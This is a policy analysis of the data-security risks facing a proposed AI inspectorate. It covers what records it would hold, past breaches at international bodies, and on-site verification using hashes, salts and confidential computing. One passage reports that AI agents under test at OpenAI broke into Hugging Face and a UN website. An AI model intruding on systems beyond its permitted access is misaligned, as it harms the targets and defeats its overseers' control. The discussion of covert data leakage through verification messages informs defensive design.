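The most sensitive records would come from checking how a host trained a model. Under the re-running proposals, the host keeps the training data, the settings, the random numbers it used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Inspectors pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them on trusted computers, and see whether they get approximately the same result. An inspectorate with a copy of these records would have both the finished model and everything needed to recreate it.

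A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A rival or a hostile state could start using a stolen copy almost immediately, and a criminal group could retrain it to remove its safeguards. The theft would do commercial damage until an equally good model was freely available, but a model that could help someone build a weapon would stay dangerous for longer. With only a cryptographic commitment to the weights, the inspectorate could later confirm that the host had not substituted another model, but it could not test what the model could do.

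Training code is tiny by comparison. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses requiring hosts to submit their training code so that inspectors can check it for prohibited new methods. Competitors would most like to see those same methods, and a few kilobytes could be enough to describe one. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could require the rule for updating weights to fit into fewer than 10,000 characters, roughly four pages. A method would stay secret until rivals found the same idea or the host published it, which could take months or years.

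Inspectors might also need samples of the training data, for example to enforce a limit on the amount of text written by other AI models. Checking how a host uses a finished model would require records of users' questions and the model's answers, which Baker and colleagues say could include medical details or classified intelligence. Some AI companies offer customers a service that keeps no such records, so an agreement could create sensitive files that would not otherwise exist. Storing the data would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping it for perhaps a few days, but a medical record that leaked in that time could embarrass or endanger the patient for life.

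### People who talk to inspectors

Large AI projects employ hundreds of people who might notice a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that hosts regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectorate controls, where they could speak privately. All visits would last equally long, so the host could not tell from the timing who had reported something.

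Notes from these conversations would be small enough to attach to an email and, if stolen, would endanger people more than anything else in the archive. A company could dismiss an employee it identified, and an authoritarian government could imprison the employee or threaten their family. The danger could last for the rest of the employee's life. Removing names might not prevent identification. One academic told Baker and colleagues that only a handful of American research groups are very good at attacking hardware security, and that they all know one another. The contents of a report about chip tampering might therefore identify its author. Payment records could also identify people if the inspectorate offered rewards.

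The inspectorate would also hold information from governments. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies help locate existing chips, and a file on a suspected site could reveal how an agency had found it. If a finding was unclear, Baker and colleagues would let inspectors take more samples and, in extreme cases, read the host's code directly. The inspectorate could therefore hold the most data on hosts that had come under suspicion, including some that turned out to have done nothing wrong.

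### What the records reveal together

Many of these records would do little harm on their own. Electricity suppliers know roughly how much power a data centre uses, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of it. Together, however, the records could reveal things the host had never declared.

Suppose a thief finds 100,000 H100s at one address in the register, and the site's power readings show 60 days of steady work. Baker and colleagues put the H100's top speed at just under 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and training commonly achieves about half of that. At that rate, the chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, some 500 times the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. The amount of computing used in training is a rough guide to a model's abilities, so a competitor could estimate how good an unannounced model would be and when to expect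 it.

A foreign government could use the complete register to work out a country's total AI computing capacity, and the power readings to see how much of it was idle and available in a crisis. No single company could supply this information, because each knows only its own sites, but the inspectorate would have records on all of them, probably in the same format.

Combining files could also expose a whistleblower. Having employees make equal visits to the inspectorate protects them only if nobody can connect a visit with a later inspection. If inspectors arrived unexpectedly at a particular rack of computers, a thief with the visit log and the camera footage could work out which employees worked near that rack and had recently visited the inspectorate. An inspectorate that copied the OPCW's classification rules would have to protect a combination of files more strictly than any one of them.

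### An invented site with 100,000 chips

In an invented example, a company runs a data centre with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers. In one year it spends 120 days training a model with a trillion weights, then offers the model to the public. The inspectorate keeps copies of everything it uses.

| Record | Invented assumption | Size for the year | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | 1 kilobyte per chip | 100 megabytes | Military targeting, theft of chips |
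| Building and power plans | Drawings and photographs | 10 gigabytes | Military targeting, sabotage |
| Camera footage | 400 video cameras at 4 megabits a second | 6.3 petabytes | Pressure on staff |
| Power readings | One 8-byte reading per server per second | 3 terabytes | Commercial loss |
| Network samples | One byte in a billion from a 100-gigabyte-a-second link on each server | 39 terabytes | Commercial loss, exposure of users |
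| Weights | One checkpoint a day during training | 240 terabytes | Theft of the model |
| Training code and settings | Complete copy | 50 megabytes | Commercial loss |
| Training data | Samples only | 1 terabyte | Commercial loss, exposure of individuals |
| Users' conversations | 100,000 a day at 5 kilobytes | 180 gigabytes | Exposure of individuals |
| Interview notes | 300 staff, two visits each, 20 kilobytes a visit | 12 megabytes | Danger to individuals |

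Camera footage makes up about 96 per cent of the archive but would not be among the five most damaging losses. Any ranking is a matter of judgement because it has to weigh a company's money against people's safety. A ranking based mainly on how quickly the harm follows and whether anyone can undo it might be as follows.

1. The final weights, at two terabytes, because a thief could use them at once, the company could not recall them, and the harm could extend to people with no connection to the site.
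2. The interview notes, because a leak could cost employees their freedom and would discourage others from speaking.
3. The training code and settings, which would help a rival to build the next model as well as copy this one.
4. The users' conversations, which could expose a great many people, though most conversations are probably dull.
5. The building and power plans, which are dangerous only to a site that somebody is willing to attack.

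This order would change with circumstances. In a war, the building plans could come first. If the host government imprisons its critics, the interview notes should arguably come first. They would also come first if the inspectorate held only a cryptographic commitment to the weights, because intruders could not steal the weights from it.

### Comparison with nuclear and chemical secrets

Losing software secrets is often thought to be worse than losing secrets about a nuclear or chemical plant, because a thief can use software at once, while someone with stolen plans still needs materials and years of work. There is good historical evidence that stolen plans take years to use. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from his job with a Dutch contractor. Pakistan then needed years, and parts from suppliers in several countries, before it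 could enrich uranium for a weapon.

The claim holds for weights, except that the thief also needs chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the invented model would need 25 of them just to hold its weights. These would cost far less than an enrichment plant, and without an agreement a thief could rent them. Under the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose, the thief would have to run the model in a monitored facility, where inspectors might notice. However, engineers often compress weights to one byte each, and the model would then fit on 13 chips, which is below the limit. The agreement would therefore hinder the use of stolen models but not prevent it.

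Training code is more like Khan's designs. A criminal who stole it could do little except sell it, but a rival company with its own chips and engineers might use it within weeks. As with a chemical process, how quickly a stolen method does harm depends on what the thief already has.

The claim also leaves out nuclear and chemical secrets that are useful immediately. A competitor that obtained the customer list and order sizes OPCW inspectors see in a factory could undercut the firm the following week. The nuclear inspectors' questions that Iran reportedly obtained would also have been useful the same day. Leaking the names of people who help an inspectorate is as dangerous in one field as in another, and the experts on Parastoo's list received threats when it was first published.

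AI secrets probably lose their value sooner than nuclear secrets. Libya was still buying equipment based on Khan's stolen designs around 2000, whereas a company's best model may be ordinary within a few years. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to protect commercial data very well while it was new, but could delete much of it early, which would not be sensible for weapons designs. Interview notes and users' conversations would stay sensitive for longer.

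Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments may one day consider code and weights as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. The comparison may understate the difficulty. The two superpowers could exchange the locations of their bases without giving each other any missiles, but a state that handed over its weights would give its rival the model itself.

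## How data could leak from an AI inspectorate

Suppose inspectors fit a network tap at the invented data centre, and during training it records a short burst of traffic between two servers. The sample contains fragments of the model's weights. Over the next few years the inspectorate sends it to headquarters, analyses it, shows parts of it to governments and stores it in a backup. At each step, someone new could get hold of it. This sequence is inferred mainly from nuclear inspection and from breaches at other international bodies.

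Nuclear inspection has a published method for this kind of analysis. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a paper by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, follows equipment from initial requirements through design, manufacture, testing, delivery and use to retirement. At each stage, the researchers ask who can reach the equipment, how they could attack it and what would prevent them. They do not identify faults in particular IAEA devices or estimate how often attacks happen, and they acknowledge that they knew little about how the agency ships and scraps its equipment. The method covers devices, but the same questions apply to the data a device produces.

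### The recording device

Inspection equipment is harder to protect than most equipment because it is used in a building that belongs to the party under inspection, where its owner does not control who gets near it. It also has very few buyers, so a supplier's employee who sees the order can guess where the device is going.

The host already has the data that the tap records, so a leak at this stage would mean that the tap sent a copy to somebody else, such as the intelligence service of the country that built it. The relay stations in Iraq reportedly worked in much this way.

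The inspectorate can prevent some leaks when it writes the requirements for its equipment. Haddal and colleagues advise leaving out any feature that the task does not need, such as Bluetooth or a USB port. Disabling the feature in software is weaker protection, because an intruder may be able to re-enable it. During design and manufacture, an insider or an intruder on the maker's network could alter the plans or code, and some parts may come from subcontractors. The inspectorate could require the maker to keep its development network off the internet, vet its subcontractors and admit auditors.

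Testing would catch some faults. The IAEA typically runs an unattended system at its headquarters for 90 days, the usual time between inspectors' visits. But a malicious function could stay idle during the test and start only when the device detects a particular radio signal or set of GPS coordinates. The IAEA also has an independent party look for weaknesses, under a different country's support programme from the one developing the device. If the maker later changes the device, the device needs another review.

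Approving a device can take several years, so it may lack defences against attacks that appear after it was designed. This would be a bigger problem in data centres, where companies often replace chips and network links. An AI inspectorate might have to choose between approving new taps quickly, with less scrutiny, and leaving the newest servers unmonitored. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the taps, but acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies they describe.

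### The journey to headquarters and back

If the tap encrypts the sample before sending it, someone who intercepts it learns only its size and when it was sent. Those details could still show when the site was busy. The hypothetical site's network samples total 39 terabytes a year, which a steady connection of about ten megabits a second could carry.

An intruder might do better to attack the software at either end. Haddal and colleagues recommend checking every software update against a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, sent by a different route, such as a letter or phone call. Otherwise an intruder who replaces the update on the supplier's website could replace the hash as well.

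Analysts would compare the sample with the host's declaration, which would probably arrive through a website like the IAEA's portal, and anyone on the internet can try to break into such a site. On 14 May 2026 intruders got into the application that Palestinians use to register for food aid from the World Food Programme, a UN agency. They reached the names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations of about 600,000 households in Gaza (Bir 2026, *UN food agency data breach exposes 600,000 Gaza households*). An anonymous whistleblower said that an independent expert had warned the agency about weaknesses in the application two days earlier. The Record reported that the agency shut the application down but did not say publicly how the intruders had got in, and that it was unclear whether they had passed the data on.

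Inspectors also carry data to the host country. Before a visit, they might load a laptop with the sample of the host's traffic and the questions they want to ask its engineers. The host would have little use for its own traffic, but it would want to see the questions in advance. The laptop then passes through customs and hotels. In Lausanne, the GRU got into an anti-doping official's laptop through hotel Wi-Fi. Haddal and colleagues advise inspectors to keep equipment in their physical custody throughout and switched off until they arrive.

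### The archive at headquarters

Headquarters stores the sample with data from every other host, so one intrusion could expose many hosts' data. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had a similar central store for its work helping people find relatives they have lost touch with in wars and disasters. Its servers held data from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

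On 9 November 2021 hackers broke into the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) through a flaw in a login module. The ICRC (2022) acknowledges that it did not install the fix in time. On 18 January 2022, 70 days after the break-in, it discovered that the hackers had had access to personal data on more than 515,000 people, including detainees and missing persons. It presumes that they copied the data, but does not know of anyone publishing or selling it.

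The ICRC had encrypted the data, but the hackers could read it by posing as legitimate users and administrators. *ICRC cyber-attack*, an open letter from Mardini, the organization's director-general, says they had also written code solely for the servers they attacked. The anti-malware software blocked some of their files but missed most. The ICRC found the intrusion only when it installed more advanced monitoring. It had divided its systems into separate segments, and the hackers did not reach its other servers.

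In the invented example, an intruder with 70 days could copy the entire two-terabyte finished model at less than three megabits a second, while a single video camera at the site sends four. Staff watching for sudden large transfers could easily miss the theft.

Hackers broke into the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna in July 2019 through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and the UN detected them in August. An internal UN report from September listed 42 compromised servers and another 25 that looked suspicious, according to AP's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered sophisticated hack*. The hackers had accessed the accounts of domain administrators, who can control all the user accounts in their part of the network. They had also cleared the logs that would have shown what they opened and copied. AP does not list the IAEA, whose headquarters are in the same Vienna complex,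 among the victims.

The public learned of the break-in only in January 2020, after the internal report leaked. Reuters reported that the attack had exposed lists of user accounts. The UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said that the Geneva server reporters asked about had held only non-sensitive test data and that "people who needed to be notified were notified", according to the *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*. The UN human rights office, which owned three of the compromised servers, said that it had lost nothing confidential. Both statements may be true, but the UN would have had difficulty proving them to a sceptical government because the logs were gone.

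Ian Richards, president of the UN Staff Council, asked whether staff should start putting their information elsewhere. If inspectors did that after a breach, extra copies of their data would end up on machines the inspectorate did not protect.

### Analysts' computers

An analyst has to decrypt the sample to use it, and will probably make charts and notes that include parts of it. An intelligence service can try to get this material by having someone hired. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people accused of war crimes and other grave offences, has reported an almost successful attempt to place a hostile intelligence officer there as an intern. An intern might have had little access at first, but would have been inside the building and got to know the staff.

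The ICC (2023) disclosed the espionage attempt five weeks after detecting the cyber attack. It called the attack targeted and sophisticated and promised to contact anyone whose data proved to be compromised. It did not say whether the hackers had stolen anything sensitive, as Rappler's *War crimes tribunal says September cyberattack was spying attempt* (2023) noted.

In late June 2025 the court detected a second attack. The ICC (2025) announced that it had contained the incident and was still analysing the impact, but did not mention any stolen data. A host whose secrets the court held would have learned little from these two statements except that somebody had probably got in.

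### Laboratories, contractors and governments

The inspectorate might send the sample to a university or company that knows a particular chip better than the inspectorate's staff do. The outside laboratory would have a copy on a network the inspectorate does not defend, which is the weakness the GRU apparently hoped to exploit at Spiez. In AI, the companies best able to interpret the sample may also compete with the host it came from.

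Repairs create a similar problem. Haddal and colleagues advise against sending equipment back to its vendor, because someone there could modify it. The vendor's staff could also read any samples left in a returned tap's memory. However, doing without contractors altogether would be a mistake. A security company working for the ICRC spotted the anomaly that exposed the intrusion there.

Governments would normally receive only the finding. If the host disputed it, though, they would probably ask for the evidence, and part of the sample could then go to dozens of foreign ministries. Attackers also target diplomats. In November 2026 hackers accessed staff contact details at the foreign ministry of Austria, where the IAEA has its headquarters, including those of employees at missions abroad (Paganini, 2026, *Cyberattack on Austrian Foreign Ministry Exposes Diplomatic Staff Data*). South Korea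 warned its diplomats in July that they could be at risk after a ten-month breach of an education system (Fadilpašić, 2026, *South Korea warns diplomats they could be at risk following hack*). Losing contact details is less serious than losing an inspection file, but attackers can use them to identify whom to deceive to get one.

### Backups and retired equipment

Once the inspectors have settled their question, they may delete the sample from the archive, but copies could remain in last month's backup, in an analyst's notes and at the laboratory. Programmers may also have copied it to a test machine, because real data often reveals faults that made-up data does not. Organizations tend to watch test machines less closely than machines in live use. Dujarric described the Geneva server as part of a development environment.

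Old hardware needs the same care as old files. In 2012, hackers stole a list of the IAEA's experts from an old server. Haddal and colleagues recommend erasing all data and software from a device, then keeping custody of it until its controlled destruction. If staff throw it away instead, even an unskilled attacker can retrieve it. An attacker who examined a discarded tap could also learn how its seals work and whether the inspectorate had noticed an earlier attempt to tamper with it. Staff may regard disposal schedules as unimportant and leave them where an intruder can read them.

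### How copies and years add up

The sample now exists in at least five places: the archive, a backup, an analyst's computer, a laboratory and a foreign ministry. Each additional copy makes a leak more likely. In a simple model, every copy has the same chance *p* of leaking in any year, and leaks are independent. A single copy gets through one year safely with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of at least one leak among *n* copies over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

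With *p* at 3 per cent, the chance of at least one leak is:

| Copies | Kept for 1 year | Kept for 3 years | Kept for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 6% | 17% | 46% |
| 5 | 14% | 37% | 78% |

As an illustration, if each copy of the data had a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year, five copies kept for ten years would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one leak. The breaches at the UN, the ICRC and the ICC cannot be used to estimate a more accurate rate, because they are only cases where an intrusion is known. An estimate would also have to count comparable bodies with no known breach, some of which may have intruders they have not found.

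In this model, the risk of a leak depends only on the number of copies multiplied by the number of years they are kept. Five copies kept for two years are as risky as one copy kept for ten. An inspectorate that has to share a record widely could therefore compensate by deleting it sooner, provided it can delete every copy. This would not work for reports to governments. If 100 governments each hold a report, the same 3 per cent annual risk per copy gives a 95 per cent chance of a leak within a year. Journalists often get IAEA reports within hours, so an AI inspectorate should probably write its reports assuming that the host's competitors will read them.

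The model's weakest assumption is that the copies are independent. Copies in one organization often share software, suppliers and administrators, so a single stolen administrator account might expose several of them. If all five leaked together, and each still had a 3 per cent chance, the ten-year figure would fall from 78 to 26 per cent, but a thief would get everything at once. Connections between copies can also increase *p*. An intruder at the laboratory might find a password that works at headquarters, much as the GRU used one laptop in Lausanne to get into a network in Canada.

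The chance of a breach in one year also depends on earlier years. An undetected intruder can remain from one year into the next. But an organization usually improves its defences after a breach. Before relaunching its systems, the ICRC added two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and had outsiders try to break in. Better defences do not guarantee safety, though, and the ICC had its second incident less than two years after the first.

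### Attackers and defenders with AI

The code that hackers wrote for the ICRC's servers took skill that few groups had in 2021. AI systems could make such work easier, which would increase *p* for every copy at the same time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced models can carry out cyber attacks. These tests usually take place on simulated networks, and success in one does not show that a model could break into a well-defended organization. An inspectorate would still have reason to follow the results. Those on supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers, would be especially relevant because an inspectorate would depend on a few specialized suppliers.

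AI agents have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. An independent report found that OpenAI's agents had also intruded on a UN website, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper that summarized reporting by The Wall Street Journal. An inspectorate might therefore suffer an intrusion that no government or criminal ordered, and find it even harder to establish a motive than the Dutch did in 2018.

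AI would also help a thief search the stolen data. Someone who stole the invented site's 180 gigabytes of user conversations would once have needed many people to find the valuable ones. A language model could sort through them much faster, so an archive's size no longer protects it much.

Unlike the IAEA and the OPCW, an AI inspectorate would inspect some companies that own the most capable hacking systems in the world, including unreleased versions without safeguards. A company under suspicion would have a motive to find out what the inspectors knew, and so would its government.

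Defenders can benefit from the same tools. The ICRC installs tens of thousands of software fixes a year, and hackers got in because it installed one too late. AI systems could help staff decide which fixes are urgent, test them, and search logs for accounts that behave strangely. They could also look for flaws in a network tap before it leaves the factory. But the best systems would often belong to the companies under inspection, and an inspectorate could hardly send its logs to those companies for analysis. It could run a freely available model on its own computers, as the IAEA does with its chatbot, but that model might be weaker than the ones its attackers have.

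## Processing data at the site and keeping only results

An inspectorate can analyse raw data inside the inspected facility and take away only its findings. This avoids making many of the copies that might leak, and the inspectorate's headquarters then has no model weights or user conversations for an intruder to steal. Someone could still steal the originals from the host, but that risk exists with or without inspections.

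The OPCW already leaves some documents at the plant, but its inspectors have seen them and can repeat what they saw. In the AI proposals, a computer would usually read the raw data and people would see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this a great improvement because both sides can examine a program, unlike a human inspector, down to the last byte to confirm that it keeps only what it needs.

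### The nuclear information barrier

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem for about three decades. Inspectors could measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead before a state dismantles it, but the full measurement might reveal how the warhead works. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the usual answer, an information barrier. This electronic or software layer hides the raw measurement and shows the inspector only whether the object passed or failed each test.

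The two sides have to choose the tests first, and a test that closely describes a real warhead may itself reveal secrets. They could instead compare the object with a reference warhead, but that works only if the reference is genuine.

Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The host needs to confirm that it is safe to use near a warhead and does not store or transmit secrets. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), the host may need intrusive access to do this, perhaps without an inspector present, giving it an excellent opportunity to tamper with the equipment.

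*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a barrier that uses no software or digital parts because nobody can yet fully inspect the microscopic structures of a modern digital chip. The researchers used it to compare an item of highly enriched uranium with a hoax made of depleted uranium, and it rejected the hoax with high confidence. In a real inspection, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on which parts of the signal to measure, how long to measure them, and which statistical test to apply.

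An AI inspectorate could use the same principle but not the same circuit. A warhead test answers a narrow question about one object. Checking a data centre means searching very large logs and repeating some of the host's computing work, which takes digital computers.

### How an AI version would work

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, sets out a detailed design. Nobody has built the whole system. At the invented data centre with 100,000 chips, it would work roughly like this:

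1. Network taps compute fingerprints of the data passing through them and send only the fingerprints to the inspectorate. The host stores the data itself and keeps a list of which job each piece belongs to.
2. The inspectorate picks some of the fingerprints at random and sends its choice into the facility over a one-way link.
3. The host loads the matching records into a small group of computers in a guarded room inside the facility, with no other connection to the outside. The two sides have examined the links that carry data in and out.
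4. The computers recalculate the fingerprints to confirm that the records are the originals. They then compare the records with the host's declaration and re-run the work to see whether it gives the same output.
5. They check the work against the agreement's rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. A signed finding leaves in a format fixed in advance, and the host receives an identical copy. If all is well, it lists only the fingerprints checked. Otherwise it points to the fingerprints of the suspicious records.
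7. The raw data stays in a sealed store at the site for a set period, and the two sides then destroy it.

The last step is an addition to Cankaya's draft, in which the host just keeps the data for as long as necessary. This step does not settle who holds the keys to the sealed store.

A host that cannot produce a record matching its fingerprint fails the check outright. If the record matches but re-running the work gives a different output, the host may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault, so the inspectorate would investigate.

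Other instruments could follow the same principle. Cankaya proposes sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers and send the inspectorate only an alarm. Cameras could probably work similarly, reporting only that someone had moved a chip.

On-site processing would not protect some of the most dangerous records, because they have to leave the site. Notes of private conversations with the host's employees cannot stay in the host's building, and the inspectorate needs the chip register at headquarters to detect when the same chip is declared in two places. The headquarters archive would be much smaller, but it would still need strong protection.

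### Commitments and salts

The fingerprints work as commitments because of the properties of the hash function that produces them. The same file always gives the same 32-byte string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. A host that hands over the hash of a log in March cannot replace the log in June without the inspectorate noticing.

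A hash can reveal a short or predictable record. If a log entry can only be "training" or "answering users", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies this to language models, which build text from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 word-pieces. An inspectorate that received a separate hash for each piece could look them all up in a table. The paper calculates that a specialised chip computing 200 trillion hashes a second could, in a month, find any meaningful passage shorter than about seven pieces.

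The paper's remedy is to hash longer stretches of text. A more general one is to add a salt, a random number the host attaches to each record before hashing it. With a 32-byte salt, someone trying to guess even a one-word record from its hash would have about 10⁷⁷ possibilities to try. The host keeps the salt with the record and presents both when the record is checked. Because the hash covers both, the host cannot change either later.

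If a tap rigged to leak data chose its own salt, it could try salts until the hash began with a byte of that data, which would take about 256 attempts on average. The host should therefore supply the salt, or both sides should generate it together. The fingerprinting paper generates other random numbers in its design with a coin-flip procedure, in which each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them.

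A host with millions of records can commit to all of them with a single hash. It hashes each record with its salt, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To reveal one record out of about a million while keeping the others hidden, the host supplies the record, its salt and the 20 other hashes (640 bytes in total) needed to recompute the final hash.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this structure to the calculations inside a model. The operator commits to the full calculation, then opens a few entries along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. This cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are moderately larger. The method relies on dissimilar models leaving different traces, so it would probably be better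 at detecting a swapped model than a small change to the model.

### How many records to check

If a share *f* of the records is false, a check of one randomly chosen record misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*. All *k* checks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of 95 per cent. Cankaya gives results for other cases.

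| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

Checking 300 records works about as well for a billion records as for a million. At the hypothetical site, which handles 100,000 user conversations a day, the on-site computers would read 300 of each day's conversations, or 0.3 per cent, and no person would read any.

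The formula assumes that inspectors choose the records after the host has committed to them, and that a check always detects a false record. Spot checks also work badly for rare violations. If one record in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. Spot checks therefore suit rules that a host can break only on a large scale, such as a ban on training large models, better than a rule against answering a particular dangerous question even once.

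### How much data a finding could carry

A corrupted on-site computer could try to hide stolen data in the findings it sends out. If the format allows one 64-byte message an hour, the computer could send about 561 kilobytes a year. At that rate, sending the hypothetical model's trillion weights, which take up two terabytes, would take more than three and a half million years. But a training method written in 10,000 characters would fit into 157 messages and could be sent in less than a week.

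A limit on size therefore protects the weights but not the ideas behind them. Protecting the ideas requires a message format that leaves the computer almost nothing to choose. If the host can predict every part of the message except a single yes or no, a year of hourly messages could carry about 1.1 kilobytes, and leaking the same method would take nine years. Some signature schemes include a random number that could hide data, so the two sides would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

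A computer could also leak information by sending its message slightly early or late. In Cankaya's design, the host's equipment receives each message and sends it on at a time the computer does not control, while the inspectorate checks that the contents have not changed. The computer could still give a wrong answer on purpose, which would block the finding and leak one bit. The two sides would have to agree how many such faults to tolerate. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter, because these machines process customers' data and model weights. One bit could, for example, tell a hostile government whether a particular dissident had used the service.

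### Who trusts the on-site computer

Confidential computing can let two parties who distrust each other share a machine. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign a report of the software it has loaded. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, each party checks the signature and compares the software's hashes with those it expects before it sends any data. The parties don't have to trust each other about which software is running, but both have to trust the chip maker.

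OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with AI companies. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, which tested an open-source model that stood in for Anthropic's own. In the next trial, the American institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute used unreleased questions to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

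The trial ran on Google's own cloud, so the company under evaluation belonged to the group that owned the hardware. An AI inspectorate working in a host's building would be in much the same position, because the host would have physical access to the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that confidential computing protects against software attacks, but that its designers have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attacks for speed. Google would have risked serious commercial harm by breaking into its own machines, but a government hiding a treaty violation might think the risk worthwhile.

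Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China. It also works on too small a scale for some checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in April 2026 that confidential computing suited limited tasks on a single chip better than whole training runs.

Examining the machine together would help, but the two sides could still miss sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any parts or changing the layout. Cankaya therefore recommends that rival states use computers from different suppliers instead of trying to build one processor that both can trust. The guarded room would hold at least three sets, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. Each set would receive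 the same records, and a finding could leave the room only if all of them produced it. A corrupted machine could not slip stolen data into a message, because the others would not produce the same message.

The two sides would then need to examine only simple parts together, such as the splitters that divide a beam of light between two glass fibres. Each party's trusted computer could also be small, because it would pass the heavy calculations to ordinary AI chips. It would not give those chips the result the host had claimed, so a corrupted chip could not simply return the expected answer.

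This arrangement fails if all the machines share a flaw, so they have to come from different suppliers. It also lets the host block any finding by making its own computer disagree. Cankaya answers that disagreement starts an investigation, so the host could not use it to obtain a clean result.

Harack, and Scher and Thiergart, consider running the checks instead in a secure data centre that all parties trust. Guarding and equipping one building would be simpler than protecting a room at every site. But the raw data would have to leave the host's premises, and a single break-in might again expose data from several hosts.

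### Investigating an anomaly

A failed check does not show whether the host cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. If one honest check in 10,000 failed by accident, 300 checks a day would produce about 11 false alarms a year. Ordinary breakdowns would add to the confusion. The fingerprinting paper uses Meta's published figures for training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 hours of chip use, which would mean 48 a day at the invented site.

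Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, and always accepting "malfunction" as an excuse would end deterrence. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on steps that clearly establish whether a mismatch was an error or malicious, but leaves open what the steps should be.

Inspectors can return to the raw data as long as it is still in the sealed store. The on-site computers could first repeat the check and then examine more records from the same hours. If the doubt remained, the host could offer an explanation for the computers to test. As a last resort, a few named inspectors could read the disputed record on a screen at the site, with a host representative beside them, and take nothing away. The IAEA's model agreement already allows something similar for sensitive plant designs. If the host refused, the inspectorate would have to report that it could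 not resolve the question, as OPCW inspectors do when a plant withholds records.

### How long to keep the raw data

Methods of detecting violations will improve, and Cankaya sees great value in applying new software to old records. A host that wants to cheat would have to fool today's checks and also guess what later ones might look for. The commitments make this later analysis possible, because the inspectorate can confirm years afterward that the host has not altered the records. But the analysis still requires the raw data, which no new method can recover from the hashes.

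Early deletion protects the people and companies in the records, while long storage helps catch cheating. One compromise, inferred from these proposals, would be to keep each type of record for a different period. The site could delete users' conversations after a few days or weeks and keep training checkpoints and code for several years. The drawback is that inspectors would have only that short time to check a violation involving users. Whatever the periods, deletion should stop automatically for any record under dispute.

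Proving that data has been deleted is harder than deleting it. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design on a method that overwrites a computer's memory with new data. The inspector sends a starting number, from which the computer calculates enough further numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them or fetch them from another machine. Correct answers on time show that the memory had no room left for the old data.

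On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the method overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and an attached disk. From tests on faster hardware, the firm estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of modern AI servers would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours with the tray's disks included. It expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped, which could hold the invented model's training code but not its weights.

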